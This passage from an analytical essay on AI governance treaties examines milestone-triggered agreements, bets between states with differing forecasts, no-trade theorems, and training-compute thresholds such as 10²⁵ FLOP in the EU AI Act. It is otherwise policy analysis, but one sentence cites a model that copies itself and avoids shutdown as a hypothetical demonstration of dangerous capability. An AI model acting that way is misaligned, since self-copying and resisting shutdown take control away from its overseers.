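Lawsuits provide evidence from deals with real money at stake. *Contracting on Litigation* (Spier and Prescott, 2018) describes a plaintiff and a defendant who disagree about what a court will award. They can settle for a fixed sum, which ends the case, or agree on how to modify the court's decision and then go to trial. In one real case, the parties agreed to a 75/25 split, which reduced an award of $125,000 to just under $94,000. In another, a "high-low" agreement, which sets a minimum and a maximum payment, cut a $30 million award to $5.3 million. Spier and Prescott had earlier found high-low agreements in about 80 percent of more than 2,700 cases from a New York programme of shortened jury trials.

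Their model has two risk-averse parties, so each would accept somewhat less on average for more certainty. Each party knows what the other believes but keeps its own opinion. Without a contingent contract, the uncertainty of a trial gives them a reason to settle. A contract lets them reduce that uncertainty, or bet on the verdict if they disagree strongly enough, which makes a trial more attractive to both. Fewer cases then settle, and the parties spend more on litigation.

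The same thing could happen with AI agreements. Suppose two states could sign modest restrictions that start now and leave each of them 5 better off. They could instead sign the pure bet from the first case, with a payment of 20, from which one expects to gain 16 and the other 10. If they can sign only one, both prefer the bet, and they give up a certain joint benefit of 10 for an agreement that may make them jointly worse off and cannot make them jointly better off. Anyone who thinks restrictions are urgent therefore has reason to worry about offering governments a milestone trigger before those governments have seriously considered immediate limits. This objection is weaker if no immediate agreement is available, which seems to be the case between Washington and Beijing at present.

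Whether the bet is a good choice depends partly on whose forecast is used to judge it. Spier and Prescott evaluate contracts in two ways. One uses each party's own beliefs, which gives a combined expected gain of 26 in the first case. The other applies a single probability to everyone, because people who disagree cannot all be correct. At any probability between the two states' forecasts of 0.1 and 0.6, the combined result is a loss of between 4 and 24. Spier and Prescott admit that the second method is paternalistic, but they point out that the parties would choose it if they had to decide before forming their beliefs. It seems the better standard for a treaty, because citizens will live with the actual outcome, whatever their government expected.

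Such disagreement can last. Spier and Prescott cite a study of practising litigators in which experienced lawyers were as overconfident as inexperienced ones, and their overconfidence did not fade as the trial approached. Governments might be just as reluctant to revise their AI forecasts, which would leave more time to arrange a bet but also make an unpleasant surprise more likely.

### The Law of the Sea negotiations

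In the 1970s, states negotiated over deep-seabed mining, another industry that did not exist yet. It would collect manganese nodules, lumps of rock that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Expectations were high. *A theoretical analysis of the Law of the Sea negotiation* (Kikugawa, 1999) recounts that in 1965 John Mero estimated that the Pacific held 1.66 trillion tons of nodules, and predicted that mining could start at any time and would be profitable. The developing countries wanted a strong international body to control the mining and share its benefits. The industrialised countries, whose companies had the technology, wanted a body that did little more than register claims or issue licences.

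James Sebenius analysed the talks in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984), including the agreement on the financial terms of mining and a computer model's role in reaching it. According to Bräuninger and König's *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons* (2000), he took account of differences in states' probability assessments, risk aversion and time preferences. The probability assessments and time preferences correspond to the forecasts and discount rates in the model above, and differences in risk aversion give states another reason to trade.

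*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) argues that an independent and credible model can help negotiators build an agreement from their differences, and can let them abandon an entrenched position without appearing to concede to an opponent. A shared forecasting model might therefore be useful for a milestone-triggered agreement even if neither government believed all of it. But if the model led both governments to adopt the same forecast, they would lose any deal that relied on their disagreement.

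#### Payments that depend on the mining

A royalty is a simple way to make such payments depend on what happens. The miner owes a percentage of the metals' value, so it pays nothing if mining never starts and more if the metals turn out to be valuable. The two sides would need to agree on a forecast to set a fixed fee, but a recipient who expects high values and a miner who expects low ones can each think the same royalty favours them.

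Negotiators at the International Seabed Authority, which the treaty created, are still using this approach. In November 2022 they worked on draft text for a two-stage royalty based on the value of the metals (IGF, 2023). Under a principle agreed in 1994, payments must be fair to both the miner and the Authority, and rates must fall within the range for similar minerals mined on land (text reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library).

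The sides in the talks rely on different forecasts. DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) compared an African, a Chinese and a German financial model with one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The African model valued cobalt nearly 30 percent higher than the next-highest forecast. As a simplified example, suppose the African negotiators expect the metal to be worth 130 and a miner expects 100. A 4 percent royalty is then worth 5.2 to the negotiators, while the miner expects to pay only 4. This is the favourable arrangement from the first case, since the side that pays if mining succeeds expects less from it.

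But the parties still had to agree on the rate, and the Chinese model supported a rate of no more than 2 percent. Forecasts can also serve as bargaining positions. Negotiators have a reason to predict high profits if they want a high royalty and low profits if they want a low one, so published models may overstate how far apart the sides are. Governments discussing an AI trigger would have similar reasons to skew their timelines.

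#### A concession now for a concession later

The talks also included something like the payment at signing. The United States first wanted a conference limited mainly to territorial waters and navigation. Kikugawa writes that the United States accepted a wider one because it expected a package deal to quickly secure its main objective, freedom of navigation, in return for concessions elsewhere, particularly on seabed mining. Navigation rights would be useful at once, while the mining concessions would matter only if the industry developed. An AI agreement could similarly pair an immediate benefit in trade or security with a restriction that might never take effect.

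The United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany and Italy were among the countries that rejected the new regime in 1982. Bräuninger and König attribute much of this opposition to the Authority's rules for making future decisions, and add that compulsory sales of technology to developing countries became another major dispute. In 1994, just before the convention came into force, the other states made major concessions, including looser limits on production and more weight for the industrialised countries in decisions. Careful financial terms were not enough, because the most powerful states disliked the body that would apply the agreement and could stay out until the others changed it.

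Meanwhile, the forecasts of rapid progress failed. In 1974 Evan Luard wrote that commercial mining would probably take "only a few years". In 2020, DSM Observer's *Negotiations continue over the Financial Model* joked that the industry was approaching its fifth decade of being less than ten years away. A state that had given up something valuable for a share of the royalties would have received nothing by then. In an AI agreement, the side that expects the milestone early would take the same risk with anything it gave up at signing. AI companies already sell working products, however, so the precedent is a reason for caution about confident dates but little evidence of how soon AI will reach any particular milestone.

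### Deals that need uncertainty but no disagreement

States can also gain from an early agreement when their forecasts are identical. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines deals that don't depend on disagreement about the odds, but that the parties must make before an intelligence explosion reveals who has won. In the main example, the United States and China agree to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise get a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly everything.

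Suppose two states are racing for control of 10,000 units of resources, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. The loser would be left with 1 unit. Both states value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. On that scale, 10,000 units score 4 and 1 unit scores 0, so the race is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each state would therefore prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the race. An even split would give each of them 5,000, fifty times that minimum. After each state receives its 100 units, 9,800 remain to bargain over, which Forethought calls the surplus.

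The surplus shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable:

| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus | Share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 879 | 8.8% |

Both states would accept an even split as long as the American chance is between about 8 and 92 percent. At 99 percent, the United States would demand at least 91 percent of the resources, and China would accept about 0.01 percent.

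Forethought concludes that waiting reduces the expected surplus. If the two states think the odds are even but expect next year's evidence to move them to 90 percent for one side or the other, they can expect the surplus to fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side the evidence favours. Rational forecasters cannot expect their own probability to move in a particular direction, since they would already have adjusted it. Because the surplus curve bends downward, the expected loss from moving towards certainty therefore outweighs the expected gain from moving towards even odds. The stronger side may still prefer to hold out for a better share, but the weaker side can offer it part of the surplus that delay would destroy.

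All of this gain comes from risk aversion. If both states wanted as many units as possible on average, their minimum demands would add up to 10,001, one more than the total, and no division would satisfy both. A government that believes its values should prevail everywhere might prefer the gamble to half the resources. The example also assumes that one side will certainly win if there is no deal, and that the parties can enforce the division. Forethought considers deals between great powers the most promising but least tractable of those it examines, because a state that becomes confident of winning would have a strong reason to break its promise.

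Disagreement tends to hurt resource-sharing agreements when each state is optimistic about its own chance of winning. With the same numbers, if each state puts that chance at 90 percent, each demands at least 3,981 units, and they can still agree because the total is below 10,000. At 95 percent, each demands at least 6,310, and the deal fails. Resource sharing therefore suits governments that are unsure they would win, while a pure bet on a milestone suits governments that are confident in opposite forecasts.

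Parties with the same forecast can also trade because they tolerate risk differently. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if future resources are plentiful and 10 if they are not, and both consider the two outcomes equally likely. Annie cares only about the average, while Bob fears ending up with little. He agrees to give her 30 in the good outcome, and she agrees to give him 8 in the bad one. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and the smallest guaranteed amount he would accept in place of his gamble rises from 31.6 to 35.5. An AI agreement could similarly insure a cautious government by giving it more help if progress turned out faster than expected.

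Shared uncertainty could also make a milestone-triggered agreement acceptable without payment. In the second case, one state gains 100 from the restrictions and the other loses 60. If each state thinks it has an even chance of being ahead when the trigger fires, each expects to gain 20. Both can then sign regardless of when they expect the trigger to fire. A state that is more than 62.5 percent sure of losing will want compensation. If American officials believe Trump's claim about their country's lead, they may already be that sure.

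## What an offer to sign reveals about the state that makes it

A state should often revise its forecast after hearing the other side's offer, although the model in the previous section assumed that it doesn't. A government that offers a lot in exchange for restrictions tied to a milestone may have seen evidence that the milestone is close, and the government receiving the offer has to allow for that. If both governments would make the same forecast given the same evidence, this suspicion is enough to rule out a pure bet between them.

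### An offer that defeats itself

Take the pure bet again, in which the restrictions would bring the early-expecting state 60 and cost the late-expecting state 100. The early-expecting state offers 30 at signing. The late-expecting state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has seen internal test results that put the probability of the trigger firing at 0.9. If there are no such results, it thinks the right figure for both of them is 0.1. Its overall probability is

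> 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

It therefore expects to lose 26, and a payment of 30 seems to leave it 4 ahead.

But only a rival with the results would offer 30, because it values the restrictions at 54 on average, while a rival without the results values them at 6. Once the late-expecting state works this out, it puts the probability at 0.9 and its expected loss at 90, so it refuses.

Changing the payment doesn't produce a deal. Only a rival that has the results would offer more than 6. The late-expecting state wants 90 from such a rival, which will pay at most 54. Any rival might offer 6 or less, so an offer that low doesn't show whether the rival has the results, but the late-expecting state still wants 26.

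Bidders at an auction have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. According to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, rational bidders adjust their bids to account for the curse. The late-expecting state can likewise demand more, but here it would have to demand 90, and its rival would reject the deal.

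### The theorems behind the objection

The general argument relies on priors, posteriors and common knowledge. A prior is the probability someone assigns to an event before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Two people have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Suppose it is common knowledge that one government puts the probability of the trigger at 60 percent. Then any secret evidence it might hold, given what is common knowledge, must lead it to 60 percent, or the other government could not be sure of the figure. The probability based on common knowledge alone is an average over all that possible evidence, so it must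 also be 60 percent. If it were also common knowledge that the other government's figure was 10 percent, the same reasoning would make that probability 10 percent. But two governments with the same prior must have the same probability based on common knowledge, so they cannot "agree to disagree".

*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four assumptions that the proof needs but the theorem does not state. One is that the parties have common knowledge of which prior they share. Another is that they have common knowledge that each revises it by the standard rule for new evidence. Two governments could start from identical priors and still disagree because neither was sure that the other shared its prior.

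*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) extended the reasoning from opinions to trades. Its theorem assumes that nobody likes risk for its own sake and that the parties start from a position where, judged by their prior beliefs, no trade could make one better off without harming another. The parties may disagree about how likely an event is, but they must agree on how likely each observation would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. If private information then arrives, it can be common knowledge that they are all willing to trade only if the trade leaves each of them indifferent. Since no other gains from trade remain, anyone who proposes a trade must be hoping to win a bet, and the other side's willingness to accept is a bad sign for the proposer.

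The theorem does not rule out a first agreement between two states with opposite forecasts, because both can still expect to gain from it. It applies more strongly to later changes. If the states have already signed the best deal that their original forecasts allowed, and one of them then runs secret tests and proposes a higher threshold, the other should refuse.

Milgrom and Stokey describe a one-dollar bet between two people who have the same prior about whether an event will happen. The believer wins if it happens, and the doubter wins if it doesn't. The evidence can take five forms, and each person can only partly tell which form it has taken.

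| Form of evidence | Probability of this form and the event | Probability of this form and no event | What the believer knows | What the doubter knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the evidence takes form 3. The believer knows that the form is 3 or 4 and puts the chance of the event at two-thirds. The doubter knows that it is 2 or 3 and puts the chance at one-third, so both want to bet. A little suspicion won't stop them, because the believer can work out that the doubter, going by its own evidence, would want to bet under either form. The doubter's acceptance therefore seems to reveal nothing.

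Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, modelled what happens when two such people discuss a bet before making it. In the table's example, the doubter first says yes. This rules out form 1, because anyone who knew it was form 1 would refuse to bet against the event. The believer then says yes, which rules out form 5, because it favours the doubter, and form 2, because a believer who had narrowed it to 1 or 2 would now know it was 2 and refuse. Only forms 3 and 4 remain, so the doubter, who had narrowed it to 2 or 3, now knows it is 3. The odds are then even and the bet is worth nothing on average, so a doubter with any dislike of risk withdraws.

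Geanakoplos and Sebenius show that simple discussion leads two people to abandon any proposed bet in this way if they share a prior and it is common knowledge what kinds of evidence each might have. Milgrom and Stokey reach the same result without any conversation, since fully rational people can go through the steps in their heads.

### When the priors really differ

The most important reply to the objection is that governments may disagree for reasons other than secret evidence. Suppose the early-expecting state would put the probability of the trigger at 0.6 even without any internal results. It would offer up to 36 without results and up to 54 with them. An offer of 30 could come from either kind of rival, so the late-expecting state learns nothing from it. That state still expects to lose 26, which is less than the 30 offered, so it accepts. It would refuse the more generous offer of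 40, because only a rival with results would go that high.

The deal also depends on how likely the late-expecting state thinks hidden results are. At a payment of 30, it will sign if it puts the chance at 25 percent or less. A rival without results would pay at most 36, which raises the limit to 32.5 percent. If the late-expecting state puts the chance any higher, no payment will produce a deal.

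The late-expecting state must also believe that its rival was confident all along. If it is only 50 percent sure that a rival without results would be this confident, an offer of 30 raises the chance of hidden results from 20 percent to a third, and the expected loss rises to about 37. A government that published short timelines years ago can therefore make a more credible offer than one that changed its mind last month. Offering a choice of terms, which Eliaz and Spiegler treat as a way to find out what the other side believes, may not help, because a rival with secret results can choose whatever a merely confident one would.

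The early-expecting state also has reason to be suspicious. The reader who commented on MacAskill's convention, published by Forethought, expected some countries to concede more because they thought they would never have to honor those concessions. Such a country may have private information, for example that its own best project has stalled. An early-expecting state that gives up 30 for restrictions worth 60 if the trigger is met needs the trigger to be at least 50 percent likely, so lowering its estimate from 60 to 45 percent would make it withdraw.

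### Forecasters who argued and hardly moved

If people disagree about AI only because they have seen different evidence, sharing that evidence should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

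At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10 percent. By the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 percent, and many of those who had changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

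*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a larger tournament. Specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither group changed the other's views much. Academics who run joint studies with their opponents seem somewhat more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

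These studies support the reply only in part. The participants were forecasting catastrophe, which involves much more than the date of a milestone, and the institute had chosen them because they disagreed. The two groups nearly agreed on the probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, putting it at 88 and 90 percent. They disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. A failure to converge also does not prove that people have different priors, because they may be stubborn or reluctant to break with colleagues. The institute found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

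Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about causes and forecasts rather than facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the premises behind opposed opinions about existential risk from AI. About 40 percent of the root disagreements were about how causes lead to effects, and 26 percent were about forecasts. Factual claims accounted for 19 percent, although they made up 39 percent of all premises. Secret test results don't explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

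A test result could still change a sceptic's mind. The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theory but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, such as a model that copies itself and avoids shutdown. A laboratory is likely to see such a demonstration first. Even a state that firmly disagrees with its rival and expects the milestone late therefore has reason to care what the rival has seen.

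### What unreleased models and classified projects hide

Published results can lag well behind the best private model. At the doubling rate that Kokotajlo estimated, a laboratory whose internal models were six months ahead of METR's published result for Mythos would already have passed the eight-hour milestone in the sample clause. One side could then know that the milestone had been passed while the other was still betting on when it would happen.

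A rival's offer to sign is hard to attribute to different priors alone, because the rival's confidence could come from a long-held belief or from a recent test result. Suspicion should be strongest when the rival has the leading laboratories. It should be weaker if the rival's government knows little about its own companies' unreleased models, since its offer then reveals little about them.

Classified projects are a further difficulty because the theorems assume that each side knows what the other might know, even if it doesn't know what the other has seen. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* questions what could justify this assumption. A government that has never heard of a secret programme cannot put a sensible probability on its results. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret facilities probably did not exist yet, but a state that expects the milestone late would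 need to stay fairly sure of this throughout negotiations. If it isn't suspicious enough, it may be fooled into accepting the bet.

### Letting a third party set the terms

A mediator could propose the payment and the threshold, so neither state would reveal anything by naming them. Sebenius's idea of a credible computer model that both sides use would have a similar effect. But each state would still have to accept, and accepting also reveals information. If a mediator proposes 30 in the opening example, a rival with the results accepts and a rival without them refuses. The late-expecting state knows that the treaty will take effect only if its rival has the results, so it refuses too.

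A mediator is more useful when the priors differ. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, analysed a bet whose odds an outsider sets. Two people with different priors each see a private signal between 0 and 1, and higher signals are more likely if the event will happen. They decide simultaneously, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept. In his main example, they can bet only if one person's prior odds are more than four times the other's. Odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so priors of 0.6 and 0.3 are too close, because their odds differ by a factor of only 3.5.

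Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.1 differ by a factor of 13.5 in odds. The restrictions in the pure bet do more harm than good, which raises the required gap to a factor of eight at a payment of 20, but these forecasts are still far enough apart. Without private signals, both states would therefore always sign. If each also had a private signal like those in Morris's example, his formulas imply that both would accept only about 8 or 9 percent of the time. Morris finds that, under natural conditions, better information on either side tends to widen the range of odds at which people won't bet. Unreleased models are a source of such information, and a mediator who cannot inspect them can do little about this effect.

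### Disclosing evidence before bargaining

If the early-expecting state could prove that it had no hidden results, the late-expecting state would put the probability of the trigger at 0.1 instead of 0.26. With a rival that puts it at 0.6, the range of acceptable payments would then widen from 26–36 to 10–36. This gives a rival with no hidden results a good reason to open its files. A rival that has such results lacks that reason, because once both sides put the probability at 0.9 there is no pure bet to make. If the rival was able to prove that it had no hidden results but stayed silent, the late-expecting state could infer that it had them.

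That proof is difficult to give because a government can show a test report but cannot easily show that no better model exists in a company's data centre or a classified programme. The exchanges on evaluating models before release that Bessent described in November 2026 might help with models that companies are about to launch, but they would help less with models that companies keep for internal use. A state that opened everything to inspection would risk giving its rival the technology.

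Full disclosure need not end the disagreement. Milgrom and Stokey show that public evidence rules out further trade only if the parties agree on how strongly it favours one outcome over another. Two governments could look at the same high score on coding tasks, and one might conclude that the milestone was months away while the other concluded that the model had only learned to pass that kind of test. They could then bet on the milestone because they interpreted the shared result differently.

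### Deals with a joint gain

Hidden evidence can also prevent agreements that would benefit both states. Carroll (2016), in *Informationally Robust Trade and Limits to Contagion*, studies deals that fail because each side fears what the other knows, and sets an upper limit on the average loss. Suppose the restrictions are worth 100 to the rival and cost the late-expecting state 60, with the same 20 percent chance of hidden results and the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A rival without results will pay at most 10. The late-expecting state would accept 6 if it were sure that nothing was hidden, but a rival with results could make the same low offer, so it wants at least 15.6. The rival without results therefore gets no deal, while a rival with results can still get one by offering between 54 and 90. Across both possibilities, the expected joint gain falls from 10.4 to 7.2.

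If the rival pays when the trigger fires instead of at signing, the late-expecting state can accept the deal whatever its forecast, so it has no need to ask why the rival made the offer. It only has to believe that the rival will pay. Pure bets cannot use this solution because they depend on a payment at signing.

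## Training compute as the trigger

Evidence of training compute is harder to hide than evidence of capabilities, because satellites can detect a large data centre but not what an unreleased model can do. Compute is also a number, which makes it easy to write into a treaty. But the amount needed to build a dangerous model keeps changing, so two states that bet on a FLOP threshold may not be betting on whether models are dangerous.

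### How to count it

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute in its guidelines for AI developers. One starts from the hardware:

> C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is each chip's maximum operations per second, and U is the average share of that maximum they achieve. An H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second. If 30,000 of them run for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed, they perform just over 10²⁶ operations.

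The other method starts from the model, and for many large language models it comes down to

> C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, which are mostly the weights, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model learns from. One of the Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but took more compute, about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

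The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be from 5.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.04 × 10²⁶, so the report would not settle whether the model had crossed a treaty threshold of 10²⁶. But the error matters little to a bet that runs for years. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that pace it grows 30 percent in a little over two months.

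Drafters also have to define what counts as one operation. Computers can store numbers with more or fewer bits, and training with fewer bits is faster. The Commission counts every operation equally, however many bits it uses. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so a developer who trained a model with 16-bit numbers could argue that none of the run counted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* prevents this by using the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

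### Why drafters like it

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. It tracks capability and is easy to calculate. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small developers. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model.

Developers also know early how much compute a model's training will use. The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that training requires "upfront allocation of compute resources", and developers must notify the EU within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold. A treaty with a similar rule could start its restrictions before the model existed, whereas a capability test requires an existing model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose compute because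 nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for using numbers to avoid disputes over wording.

Heim and Koessler think compute alone generally shouldn't determine which restrictions a developer faces. They would use it as a first filter, followed by tests of the model, and would accept precautionary measures based on compute if regulators could lift them later. A treaty that permanently stopped all large training runs once one run exceeded a compute threshold would go well beyond this. The 2025 version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty is closer to their advice, since crossing its compute threshold leads only to testing.

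### The thresholds in use

A developer whose model crosses the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the obligations for general-purpose models did not change.

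The Commission also uses 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Its working paper earlier in 2025 had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the Commission raised the threshold tenfold within months, before the duties started.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order, which had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have used the same number. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that lists training compute among its criteria for "critical AI".

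| FLOP | Source | What it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | Regulation | Draft treaty |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Monitoring and approval of training | Draft treaty |
| 10²³ | European Commission | Sign of a general-purpose model | Guidance, not legally binding |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of existing models | Draft treaty |
| 10²⁴ | Miotti and Wasil; Scher and colleagues | Ban on training | Draft treaties |
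| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | In force |
| 10²⁶ | Biden's executive order | Reporting | Revoked |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 1047 | Safety duties | Vetoed |

Developers have already passed most of these thresholds, so a milestone-triggered agreement would need one well above the largest training run so far. At fourfold growth a year, developers would reach a threshold a hundred times larger than that run in about three years and four months. If growth slowed to twofold a year, they would take more than six and a half years.

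### Reinforcement learning and inference

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large collection of data. They then refine it in post-training, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever scored well.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training compute. The evidence linking compute to performance comes from that stage, and other companies often modify a finished model many times, so counting those changes would mean measuring compute repeatedly. They also argued that post-training was too small to matter, usually around 1 percent of pre-training compute and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

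The European Commission counts the compute used for nearly everything that makes a model more capable before release, including reinforcement learning and generating private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for tests and failed experiments does not count.

The choice of counting method can decide whether a trigger fires. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for generating private data. The Commission's method counts all three, so the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the run crosses a threshold of 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler's method counts only the pre-training, which leaves the run 30 percent below the threshold.

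Even the broader method leaves out some important inputs. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation), the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. A single threshold also gives little guidance on models that exceeded it before the parties signed. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their 10²⁴ FLOP limit in mid-2025. Because the weights of many such models are public, the draft treaty is meant only to prevent large modifications to them, by banning further training above 10²³ FLOP.

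Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers also disagree about whether to count inference compute. The argument for counting it is that some models give better answers when they run longer on a problem, so a developer can improve results without more training. But total inference compute depends largely on how many customers a model has, so if the parties added it to training compute, a popular model might set off the trigger while a more dangerous one with few users did not. They could instead limit how much compute a model may use on one task, although a rival would find that much harder to check.

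### How a fixed line drifts

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train when two states sign an agreement, and they set the trigger threshold there. The largest training run at signing uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest run grows fourfold each year. The compute needed for the capability falls each year by a factor of three, as Scher and colleagues estimate, or by a factor of six in a faster case.

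| Years after signing | FLOP needed, falling threefold a year | FLOP needed, falling sixfold a year | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |

The trigger fires after about 20 months, when the largest run reaches 10²⁶. But the largest run is big enough to produce the capability after about 11 months at the threefold rate, or 9 months at the sixfold rate. The restrictions therefore start nine to eleven months too late, even though the threshold was exactly right when the parties signed. By the third year, a developer could produce the capability with less than a twentieth of the threshold compute.

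The delay could be longer, because this example assumes that the largest run keeps growing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. If the strongest new models don't need the most compute, capability can rise while the indicator stays the same. Post-training can also raise capability without changing the indicator if the parties count only pre-training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

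Larger training runs can also put harmless models above a compute threshold. Cheaper computing brings smaller developers above it too, which makes oversight more expensive. Heim and Koessler would lower a threshold when algorithms improve, but raise it if experience shows that the models above it pose little risk. They would also consider how many malicious actors might use AI and how well society can cope with attacks.

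The EU faces this second problem. The drafters of the safety chapter in its code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They based this on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks specific to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. As the most advanced models improve, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer among them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

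Miotti and Wasil expect their thresholds to fall over time, because better algorithms make a model of any given size more dangerous and their aim is to prevent a particular capability. The EU's threshold may rise, because better algorithms also push the frontier forward and the EU aims to regulate only the leaders. A milestone-triggered agreement is normally meant to prevent a particular capability, so drafters who adopt the EU's threshold shouldn't also copy its approach to revision.

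### Betting on a proxy

A state that bets on training compute is forecasting how much developers will spend on a single model. That spending is related to when AI will become dangerous, but a government could expect dangerous AI soon and still doubt that the trigger would fire, because it expects most progress to come from better algorithms. Another government could think AGI is fifty years away and still expect the trigger to fire within three, because it has seen how much companies are investing.

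This gap can rule out a pure bet even if neither state's timelines change. In the first case described earlier, where the restrictions would cost the late-expecting state 100, forecasts of 60 and 10 percent made any payment from 10 to 36 acceptable to both states. Now suppose those forecasts are for the dangerous capability, but the trigger is a compute threshold.

The early-expecting state thinks that in a third of the cases where the capability arrives, no run will cross the threshold. If it values the restrictions only when there is a danger to restrain, its highest offer falls from 36 to 24. The late-expecting state sees an extra 15 percent chance that somebody crosses the threshold with a harmless model. It would also lose 100 in that case, so the lowest payment it will accept rises from 10 to 25. This is more than the early-expecting state will offer, so there is no longer a deal.

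The parties could reduce the risk to the state that expects dangerous AI later by requiring a capability test after a model crosses the compute threshold. This would not help the state that expects it sooner, because a dangerous model below the threshold would never be tested. A lower threshold would help that state, but it would require more testing and give the other state more reasons to object.

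### Who may move the line

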